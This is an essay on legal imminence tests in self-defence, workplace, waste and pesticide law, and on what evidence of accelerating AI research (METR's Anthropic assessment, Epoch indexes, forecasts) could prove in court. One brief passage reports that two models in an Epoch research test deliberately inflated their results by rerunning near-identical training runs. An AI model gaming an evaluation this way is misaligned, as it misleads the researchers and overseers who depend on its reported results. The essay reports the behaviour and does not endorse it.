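# Legal imminence tests and AI warnings based on trends

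## What legal imminence means and which test applies to which action

Legal imminence is the requirement that a danger be close before anyone may take exceptional action against it. It appears in self-defence law, workplace and environmental statutes, emergency powers and American free speech law, and "close" means something different in each. Judges and legislators wrote these tests mostly with familiar dangers in mind, such as an armed man, a leaking drum or a crowd outside a jail. Warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) are often different because they describe how fast a technology is improving.

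Suppose that in November 2026 an official receives METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates the most capable AI systems, and Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had given it access to internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team worked for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The finding concerns only speed, and the speed-up had harmed no one. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's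 own early-warning threshold.

The official has a warning based on the measured direction and speed of AI progress, not on harm done or a dangerous capability already shown. Whether it justifies a stop order, a declared emergency or something harsher depends on the legal test for that action, and these tests differ considerably.

### Why the law asks for imminence

Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, explains the requirement that a threat be imminent as a proxy for the requirement that force be necessary. The further off a threat is, the more chances remain to deal with it by milder means, so force used today is probably unnecessary. In *Ha v. State* (1995), another man had attacked Ha and threatened to kill him, and the next morning Ha went looking for the man and shot him in the back. Alaska's Court of Appeals rejected his claim of self-defence because inevitable harm is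 not the same as imminent harm. Allhoff would reach the same result on necessity alone, because Ha never went to the police and so had not shown that he needed to shoot. The court's reasoning is a greater problem for AI forecasts, because a forecast of harm can be entirely right and still fail the imminence test.

Imminence also filters out weak predictions. Little can change before an attack expected within hours or days, as Lubell (2014) observes in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, but much can change before one expected in three years. The filter is crude because it excludes sound long-range forecasts along with bad ones.

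Imminence tests also limit discretion. Bakircioglu, in *The Right to Self-Defence in National and International Law*, treats imminence as the rule that confines private force to cases where public institutions offer no protection. Statutes limit officials in a similar way. Under the American workplace-safety law, reproduced in *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers* from OSHA, the agency that enforces it, an inspector who finds an imminent danger warns the workers and the employer and recommends that the Secretary of Labor seek an order from a federal court. If the court issues a temporary order without notice to the employer, the order lapses within five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily declines to seek an order, an employee at risk may sue to make the Secretary seek one.

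Some scholars think the proxy account leaves out the main point. Ferzan (2004), in *Defending Imminence*, argues that imminence separates real aggression from merely potential threats, regardless of what the defender needs. In one of her examples, which Allhoff retells, a man is having an affair with the wife of a jealous and well-armed friend. The friend will kill him on finding out but suspects nothing yet. Ferzan argues that the man may not shoot first, because the friend has not begun to aggress or even formed the intention. Allhoff accepts that he may if he has no other way to survive. If Ferzan is right, a sound forecast alone could never justify force against an AI developer that has attacked nobody and plans no attack. Her argument applies much less to a safety order, where the usual issue is whether a place or product is dangerous and the owner's intentions may be irrelevant.

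### Four quantities in one word

"Imminent" can refer to how near a harm is, how likely it is, how grave it would be, or how long effective action remains possible. *The rights and wrongs of self-defence*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, lists roughly these four considerations as now governing anticipatory self-defence between states. A fuller list by the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem, which appears in the journal *JUSTICE*, adds whether the expected attack is part of a continuing pattern of armed activity. But Akande and Liefländer (2017) comment in *Clarifying Necessity, Imminence, and Proportionality in the Law of Self-Defense* that the exact content of all three requirements remains somewhat unclear.

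A harm's nearness, likelihood, severity and the time left to prevent it can vary independently. Lightning over a golf course is a near and grave danger but is unlikely to hit any given player. Lung disease from asbestos may be likely and grave but thirty years away, while the one good chance to prevent it comes on the day the builders open the wall. A doubling in the speed of AI research bears on how near a harm may be and how long the government can still act, but it is little evidence of how likely the harm is and no evidence of how grave it would be.

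The graver the threatened harm, the less likely it has to be to justify acting. Let *p* be the probability that the harm will come if the government does nothing, *F* how bad it would be to act needlessly, and *M* how bad it would be to fail to act when the danger was real. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Lubell imagines a state that would strike first only at 95% certainty of an ordinary attack, but at 80% if the enemy had weapons of mass destruction. Under this formula, the 95% threshold implies that a needless strike is 19 times as bad as a missed attack, and the 80% threshold implies that it is four times as bad. Milder measures have a much smaller *F*, so a duty to report could rest on evidence far too weak to justify a shutdown. However grave the threat, Lubell would still require a specific and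 identifiable attack, not just a general worry about what an adversary might one day do.

### Which event has to be close

Legal texts also differ on what must be imminent. Under *harm imminence*, the injury itself must be about to happen. Under *risk imminence*, the dangerous condition must exist now, though the injury may come much later. Under the *last-opportunity reading*, a danger is imminent once waiting longer would remove the last effective chance to prevent it.

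Suppose a family draws its water from a well, and an old heating-oil tank is buried uphill. Yearly measurements show the tank's steel thinning faster each year. The tank will start to leak in June, and the oil will reach the well the following March. The ground will be too frozen to dig from November to April. Under harm imminence, the family must wait until about March, when they are about to drink the oil. Under risk imminence, they may act in June, once oil is leaking into the soil. Under the last-opportunity reading, the danger becomes imminent in late October, just before the ground freezes.

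Suppose the only excavation firm needs seven months from the first call to finish the job. The family must then call by late March, more than two months before the tank starts to leak. The tank is the same as before, and only the response time (the time from warning to effect) has changed. In March the family has only the measurements of the steel to go on, so it is in much the same position as the official with the METR report.

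Statutes differ in which test they use. Illinois allows deadly force against "imminent death or great bodily harm", which is nearly a pure harm-imminence test. In Allhoff's test case for such wording, a colleague is about to cut an astronaut's tether, leaving him adrift with two days of life support. The Illinois wording would forbid the astronaut to defend himself because his death is two days away, even though now is his only chance to prevent it. Delaware's wording, as Allhoff quotes it, requires that the *danger* be imminent, and a lawyer could argue that the danger is the cutting of the tether. The Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, instead requires that force be "immediately necessary". Its commentary would let a person stop an assailant from leaving to fetch reinforcements, which is close to the last-opportunity reading, but Allhoff finds that few jurisdictions have adopted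 this.

Workplace law combines these readings of imminence. OSHA's *Imminent Danger* treats a danger as imminent if death or serious injury could occur within a short time, for example before the agency could investigate. Harm from toxic substances need not be immediate, as long as exposure will shorten life or cause a substantial loss of physical or mental capacity. The statute itself measures the danger against the time that ordinary enforcement would take, so more dangers count as imminent when enforcement is slow.

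Lubell identifies a weakness in the last-opportunity reading, which is that someone has to name the event the action is supposed to prevent. With an enemy's weapon, that event could be the enemy acquiring it, planning to use it, or attacking with it. With AI, it could be a developer training a model that can do research unaided, the model's release, or its first use in an attack. Each choice gives a different deadline, so an official who has not chosen an event can place the "last chance" at almost any point.

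### How AI can speed up its own development

To build a better AI model, researchers think of changes to the training method, write the code, run experiments on expensive computers and study the results. AI systems now do part of this research, and *AI R&D acceleration* is the resulting faster progress. The effect can compound, because a better model does more of the research on its successor, which then arrives sooner and does even more. This loop can also stall if a step that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for computer time, comes to take up most of the time. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck of that kind for the coming year.

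In METR's pilot survey *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated the chance that, if AI matched top human researchers by 2027, AI progress would then more than triple in speed. At triple speed, each year would bring as much improvement as the three years from before ChatGPT to GPT-5.

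Acceleration shortens the time left to act by more than most people expect. If a dangerous capability is four years away at the old pace, and a government needs two years to pass a law and bring it into force, the government can watch for two years before starting. If the pace doubles, the capability is two years away and the government must start today. If the pace doubles again after twelve months, the capability arrives eighteen months from now, and a law begun today takes effect six months too late.

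Injury may still be far away on that date. A capability harms no one until someone misuses it or a system that has it behaves badly in the world, and either could take years. Some remedies become unavailable much sooner. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, no order to the company can recall the copies. The deadline under the last-opportunity reading could therefore pass years before harm is imminent. The figures in this example are invented. METR's doubling concerns well-defined tasks at one company and doesn't show how far away any particular danger is.

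### Proof, and the test for each action

The burden of proof determines who must persuade the decision-maker, and the standard of proof determines how convincing the evidence must be. LibreTexts' *Self Defense* explains that Alaska's prosecutors must disprove self-defence beyond a reasonable doubt, while some other states treat it as an affirmative defence, which the accused must usually establish. Two less demanding standards are "clear and convincing" evidence and the "preponderance" of the evidence, which means more likely than not. For force between states, Lubell reports the view that evidence should be clear and convincing, and notes that the International Court of Justice refused to rely on unsigned and unauthenticated documents when Uganda claimed self-defence. A government that wants to stop a company's work will normally carry the burden, and meeting it may be the hardest part in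 a case about AI. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so an official who trusts METR's conclusion may have little evidence to show a judge.

A statute's choice of verb can reduce how much evidence an agency needs. The federal waste law lets the EPA, the American environmental regulator, act against conditions that "may present" an imminent and substantial endangerment, according to the agency's guidance. An agency needs much less evidence to prove that something may present a danger than to prove that it does.

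| Contemplated action | Governing test | What has to be close |
|---|---|---|
| An order to a company | The agency's own statute, such as the "may present" clause of the waste law | Often a dangerous condition that exists now |
| A declared emergency | The emergency statute or constitution; one major American statute requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" | Varies: some statutes omit imminence, while European human rights law requires an emergency that is actual or imminent |
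| Force abroad | The right of self-defence under the United Nations Charter, read with the *Caroline* formula of an "instant, overwhelming" necessity | An identifiable armed attack |
| A restriction on speech that urges lawbreaking | *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which requires speech directed to imminent lawless action and likely to produce it | The unlawful act that the speaker urges |

Congress wrote the waste and workplace laws for dumps and factories, so they are more useful as templates for drafting AI laws than as powers to regulate AI now.

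A legislature usually doesn't need to show that a danger is imminent to pass an ordinary law. American courts uphold most economic and safety regulation if the legislature had a rational basis for it, and that basis can be a danger that is decades away or has never occurred. Congress could require AI developers to report any doubling in the speed of their research, on evidence far too weak to justify using force abroad. A law that restricts speech or another protected right must pass the stricter test for that right. Legislators can also require imminence themselves by writing the word into a power they give an agency, as the drafters of some American AI bills did in 2026.

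## What evidence of accelerating AI progress can prove

A court or minister who acts on a warning has to make findings of fact, and warnings about accelerating AI often combine four factual claims. Suppose someone warns, "AI progress has doubled in speed because AI now does much of the research, so by the end of next year one company will have a system better than all its researchers, and criminals will use it to black out a city." Like the buried oil tank example, this contains a measurement, a claim about cause, an extrapolation and a link to a particular harm. Each needs its own evidence, and an official can accept one and reject another.

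| Finding | The oil tank | The AI warning | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The steel thinned faster this year | Models improved faster this year | Repeated readings on a scale that keeps its meaning |
| Cause | Acid soil is eating the steel | AI is doing part of the research | Evidence against the other possible causes |
| Extrapolation | The tank will leak in June | A capability will arrive by a certain date | A method with a good record of prediction |
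| Link to harm | Oil will reach the family's well | The capability will lead to a named injury | A route from capability to injury, with odds for each step |

For AI, the link to harm is usually the hardest of the four to prove. It is fairly easy to prove for the tank, because a hydrologist can work out where oil will flow.

### What was measured

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public measurement of accelerating AI progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast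 since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval assumes one way of analysing the data. Other ways gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when the team included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's lawyers would start with 1.1, which would mean that progress has barely sped up. But all these estimates are above 1, so it is much safer to find that progress sped up than that it doubled.

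Descriptions of the finding should also keep METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result more broadly, as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. Tasks with clear answers are easier to score than most real work, and a model can be very good at those tasks without being very good at real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index.

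That public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a partial check on METR. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. A rise of 14 points a year from the September 2024 score of about 137 would reach only 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was about six months ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. The lead over the trend is probably more than noise, since Epoch's 90% interval for the leading model in June was about six points wide. But two models are too few to establish a new rate.

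By contrast, Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. This is compatible with METR's evidence, because one company can accelerate while another does not. But it is evidence against a finding that AI progress *in general* has doubled in speed, as is METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers.

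Measurements of this kind may also get worse, so an agency that waits for cleaner data may end up with poorer data. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already answer most questions correctly and their scores have little room to rise. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's tests of public models that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

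### Whether AI caused the speed-up

The cause of the speed-up affects whether it will continue. If Anthropic had simply bought more chips, progress would slow once the company stopped buying them, but if AI is speeding up the research, better models could speed it up further.

According to Lorica, METR's team is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build a model) did not cause the acceleration. The claim that AI caused about 80% of it is much weaker. Bot Mutiny reports that METR calls this a guess and thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version.

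Human researchers can speed up AI progress for a while by finding a better technique, and this seems to have happened before with reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed acceleration, and reasoning models seemed to be driving it. Anyone who credits AI with the latest speed-up therefore has to consider whether human researchers caused it by finding another better technique.

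DeepMind's evidence about what caused its recent gains is inconsistent. In October, according to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (quoted in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Circumstances may have changed between the two accounts, or he may have been speaking more loosely than the company's analysts. A judge would want him to answer questions under oath, with the latest figures from the index in front of him.

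Cotra calculates how much AI would have to be helping if it had doubled the pace of AI progress. Suppose progress normally comes equally from more training compute and from better methods, at one unit a year each. If the total doubles to four units and compute still supplies one, better methods must supply three, which is triple their usual rate. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, in the simple formula Cotra uses, tripling the output with the same experiments takes nine times the labour (three squared). Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

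This calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't prove that AI did. If the assumption is right, Anthropic's researchers should be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI, which an official can check. Staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

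In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a more direct test by Epoch of whether AI can do the research by itself. Two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Each had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human technique that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 35% of the human technique's gain, and 15% after the researchers allowed for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

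Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their records show that this was deliberate. Newer models that had probably read the human paper did not fully match it either.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and argues that most existing tests cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers. This evidence counts strongly against a warning that AI already runs the research loop unaided, but less strongly against METR's attribution, because a tool that can't do research alone can still make researchers faster. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Epoch's result covers only one technique and models released in June and July, and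 Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

### From past speed to a date

METR published no forecast of future models, so an official who needs dates has to look elsewhere. The most prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that models when AI might automate its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" sometime in 2027. They roughly mean AI that a company would choose, with no human researchers, over the best human team in the world with no AI.

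They reached this date by several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up reported by staff gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027. They also kept only the simulated futures from their detailed model of AI progress that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which makes it more useful to a government because a government has to know what will happen if it does nothing.

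The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on much of the same evidence. METR's assessment was the biggest single influence on the forecast, and much of the other data also comes from Anthropic. If METR misjudged how much of the acceleration AI caused, several of the dates would move together.

The group's record is also mixed. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They felt somewhat more confident but acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in their original method. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times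 in November, which is what they now take METR's report to imply. A group that thought this so unlikely three months before it apparently happened is not a reliable source for a deadline. All three of its revisions in 2026 were towards earlier dates, though, so someone could fairly argue that it has been too cautious and that the danger is closer than it thinks.

### From speed to a named harm

None of these sources measures how likely faster progress is to injure anyone. METR rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, so progress can be rapid while the present danger is low.

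Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, that is, to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. If a company then used a misaligned system to build still better AI, they think people would be in an extremely bad position. They add that China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. To find harm, an official would need evidence that the system will arrive, that it will be misaligned, that nobody will notice or stop it, and that it or its successors will then injure people in some particular way. The trend data are mainly evidence about whether the system will arrive. The other steps depend on arguments about how future systems will behave, which experts dispute much more than benchmark scores.

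Evidence of acceleration is easier to connect to a specific harm in cybersecurity. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that public discoveries of software vulnerabilities had accelerated sharply and those of mathematical results somewhat, but that discoveries of ways to make software and algorithms more efficient had not accelerated dramatically. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker into a computer system, so a government can describe the injury, the victims and how the flaw would lead to the harm. It would still have to show that attackers will use the flaws before defenders fix them, since defenders can use the same models to find flaws. An official who can prove that today's models find dangerous flaws has evidence of an existing danger, and so has little need to show a trend.

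Rapid AI progress is a good reason to act sooner against an identified danger, because it leaves the government less time to respond. A supporter of early action might argue that this makes speed dangerous in itself, but without an identified danger, the argument gives no deadline. Lubell makes this objection to the last-opportunity reading.

### How American courts treat forecasts

American courts have no general rule against predictions. How closely they examine one depends on who made it and what the government wants to do with it.

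In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal trial judges to check whether an expert witness's method is reliable before admitting the testimony. Judges may ask whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. A 2023 amendment to the federal rule on experts made explicit that the party calling the expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

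METR's measurement would probably pass, because METR uses a defined index, states its uncertainty and reports how the answer changes under other assumptions. The AI Futures dates would be less likely to pass because of the August miss. If an expert used those dates to predict a blackout or a pandemic, a judge could exclude the opinion under *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), which allows exclusion when the gap between the data and the opinion is too wide. Judges are usually less strict in emergency hearings. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court recognised that parties seeking a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts while the case continues, often have to rely on incomplete evidence.

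Courts give agencies more latitude to act on predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment, which nobody could confirm for thousands of years. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, partly because the commission had considered and disclosed the uncertainty. It said that judges should be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

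If Congress gave an expert agency power over frontier models, *Baltimore Gas* would help the agency defend a prediction that AI progress will keep accelerating. The agency would still have to explain why it gave less weight to DeepMind's steady index and Epoch's failed research agents, because a court can strike down a decision that ignores important contrary evidence. An agency that looked at the same evidence and decided to do nothing could claim the same deference, because the commission in *Baltimore Gas* had predicted that no harm would occur.

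Judges do not extend this deference to an agency's reading of the statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that courts must interpret statutes for themselves. An agency might therefore persuade a court to accept its forecast that a capability will arrive in eighteen months and still lose because the court decides that eighteen months is not "imminent".

An agency that has to ask a judge for an injunction faces a harder test. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California because it could injure marine mammals. The lower courts had allowed an injunction based on the possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court called this too lenient and held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is *likely* without an injunction. The plaintiff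 must also show that it is likely to win the case and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour the order. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Court applied the same test to a federal labour agency because Congress had not clearly told courts to use another one.

*Winter* also makes timing relevant again, because the harm must be likely to occur before the court can decide the whole case. Suppose an agency sues in January 2027, expects a final judgment in early 2028 and fears an attack in 2029. The attack would come too late to justify a preliminary injunction. But if the company plans to publish the model's weights in June 2027, the agency can argue that publication is itself the irreparable harm, because no later judgment could undo it. The agency would then have to prove the company's plans and the model's dangers, and METR's growth rate doesn't prove either.

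The burden shifts to the company if the statute lets the agency issue an order without going to court first. To suspend the order, the company has to sue and show that it is likely to win and that the order is likely to do it irreparable harm. A forecast too weak to win the agency an injunction may therefore be strong enough to defend an order already in force. Legislative drafters can affect the outcome of a case by choosing which side has to go to court.

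### Evidence that the company holds

A few companies hold most of the evidence about AI R&D acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the scores of internal models, which outsiders can't test.

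Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers go faster, a reason that a safety regulator might well accept. The redactions still make METR's conclusion hard to use in court. An expert witness may rely on material that would not itself be admissible, but the other side can demand the underlying facts in cross-examination. A METR researcher who could not disclose them would be asking the judge to take METR's word. An agency has a similar problem, because *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court decision, bars it from basing a rule on data that it keeps from the public.

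Full disclosure might not settle the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. A judge who read everything might be less certain than someone who had seen only the headline figure.

A company can also sound more certain in public than it is in private. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated without qualification that the speed-up from AI was still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference matters legally because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twofold. The private version would also be useful to an opponent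 in a lawsuit, because the hearsay rule does not bar the use of a company's own statements against it.

Courts and legislatures have ways to get such material. A judge can order a company to produce documents, limit who sees them and read the most sensitive ones in private. If the company defies the order, the judge may let the jury assume that the documents would have hurt its case. Anthropic had no duty to allow the report and defied no order by redacting it, so the redactions do not yet support that inference. Mowshowitz urges Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least show legislators what METR saw.

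When disclosure is voluntary, the company controls much of what an evaluator can establish. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. In an earlier case, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

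Anthropic gave outsiders access, and they produced the best public evidence that its research is accelerating. Officials have much less evidence about a company that gives outsiders no access. If governments used voluntary disclosures mainly to justify orders against the companies that made them, other companies would have a good reason to disclose nothing.

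## Health and environmental orders that treat a present risk as imminent

Injuries from pollution and chemicals often appear years after exposure, so a government that waited until the injury was close would usually act too late. American health and environmental statutes let agencies and courts act earlier. Judges applying these statutes have mostly required only risk imminence, which means the danger must exist now but the injury may be far in the future. The statutes are therefore a promising model for anyone with a trend-based warning, such as one that relies on METR's report.

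### Waste that may present a danger

The federal waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), covers waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". In 1976 Congress gave EPA alone the power to sue, and only over waste that "is presenting" such an endangerment. Congress changed the verb to "may present" in 1980 and let private citizens sue under the same wording in 1984.

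The Supreme Court's *Meghrig v. KFC Western, Inc.* (1996) is the leading case on that wording. In 1988 KFC found petroleum in the soil at one of its Los Angeles restaurants and, on the county's orders, spent $211,000 removing it. Three years later KFC sued the former owners to recover the money. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the oil no longer endangered anyone. Citing a dictionary, Justice O'Connor wrote that an endangerment is imminent only if it "threaten[s] to occur immediately". She also quoted an appeals court's view that there must be "a threat which is present now", though people may not feel its effects until later.

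The dictionary definition, which a company's lawyers will quote, is compatible with the sentence about a present threat, which an agency's lawyers will quote. The definition applies to the *endangerment*, and people can be in danger long before they are ill. The Court also did not need to decide how near a future injury must be, because the danger in KFC's case had already passed.

In *Maine People's Alliance and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Mallinckrodt, Inc* (2006), the First Circuit addressed future injury directly. A chemical plant in Maine had put tons of mercury-laden waste into the Penobscot River, and two environmental groups sued Mallinckrodt, a former owner. Their main expert, the biologist Robert Livingston, thought serious harm highly likely but admitted he had not done the research to establish it. Mallinckrodt argued that the statute requires a grave harm that is more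 likely than not to occur, but the court required only a reasonable prospect of a serious, near-term threat. For example, the court said, a carcinogen that escapes today poses a near-term threat even if the cancer it may cause is twenty years away. At least four other federal appeals courts had already read the clause broadly.

The groups still had to prove more than the presence of a poison. The trial judge found five times as much mercury in the riverbed as in a comparable river, and held that this was not enough by itself. But microorganisms were turning the mercury into methylmercury, which attacks the nervous system even in low doses and was building up in animals along the food chain. In *Simsbury-Avon Preservation Club v. Metacon Gun Club* (2009), another appeals court rejected a claim over lead at a shooting range. The lead exceeded Connecticut's clean-up standards, but the plaintiffs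 had no good evidence of a realistic way for it to reach anyone.

The order in *Mallinckrodt* required the company to pay for a study of whether the mercury was doing harm and, if so, how to clean it up. The laboratory work alone would probably cost about $4 million. The First Circuit compared Livingston's evidence to smoke that justified looking for a fire. Its decision is good authority for making a company investigate a danger, but much weaker authority for shutting the company down on the same evidence.

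The court also warned against applying RCRA's meaning of "imminent and substantial endangerment" to other statutes. Older cases had suggested that the phrase has a stricter meaning in provisions that Congress headed "Emergency Powers", a heading that RCRA's provision lacks. Anyone drafting an AI law should therefore specify what must be imminent, including in definitions like that of "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill.

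### Pesticides and the length of a hearing

Pesticide law defines "imminent" more exactly. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a manufacturer needs a registration, a kind of licence, to sell a pesticide. EPA can cancel the registration, but the manufacturer may first demand a hearing, which can take a long time. In the meantime, EPA can suspend sales if the pesticide is an "imminent hazard".

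In December 1970 the Environmental Defense Fund asked EPA to suspend aldrin and dieldrin, two related insecticides that had raised concerns about cancer in laboratory animals. EPA began to cancel the insecticides' registrations but refused to suspend them. Farmers mostly put the chemicals into the ground, where EPA thought they were unlikely to spread, and total use was falling. The group challenged the refusal in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), the court cautioned EPA against limiting "imminent hazard" to a crisis. The court considered it enough that serious harm was substantially likely "during the year or two" that the cancellation proceedings would realistically take.

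FIFRA now defines "imminent hazard" in much the same way. If cancelling a pesticide's registration takes two years, EPA asks what two more years of use would do. If Congress shortened the process to three months, some of the same hazards would no longer be imminent, even though the chemicals had not changed.

The pesticide test differs from the last-opportunity reading, which depends on how long effective action remains possible. Suppose a company will publish a model's weights six months into an eighteen-month proceeding, and the first attack using them will come two years after that. The danger is imminent before publication under the last-opportunity reading, but under the pesticide test a lawyer would have to persuade the court that publication is itself the serious harm, or at least equivalent to exposure to a poison.

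The 1972 decision did not require EPA to suspend the insecticides. The court sent the matter back because EPA had promised to weigh their benefits against their dangers and had then discussed only the dangers. A later decision by the court, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. E.P.A*, recounts that EPA refused again in December 1972 and that cancellation hearings began the following August. A year into the hearings, EPA moved to suspend based on newer evidence. The D.C. Circuit upheld the suspension in April 1975, more than four years after the group filed its petition, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975). A broad reading of "imminent" allows an agency to act but does little to speed it up if it is reluctant.

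EPA also has a lighter burden of proof than most governments that try to stop an activity. In a dispute over two other insecticides, the D.C. Circuit held that once EPA makes an initial showing of hazard, the manufacturer bears the ultimate burden of proving safety (*Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, 1976, as summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter). That rule fits a system in which sellers must show that a product is acceptably safe before they can sell it. Federal law has no equivalent licence for AI models, so an agency that borrowed only the words "imminent hazard" could get the test without the favourable burden of proof.

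### Any point in the chain of events

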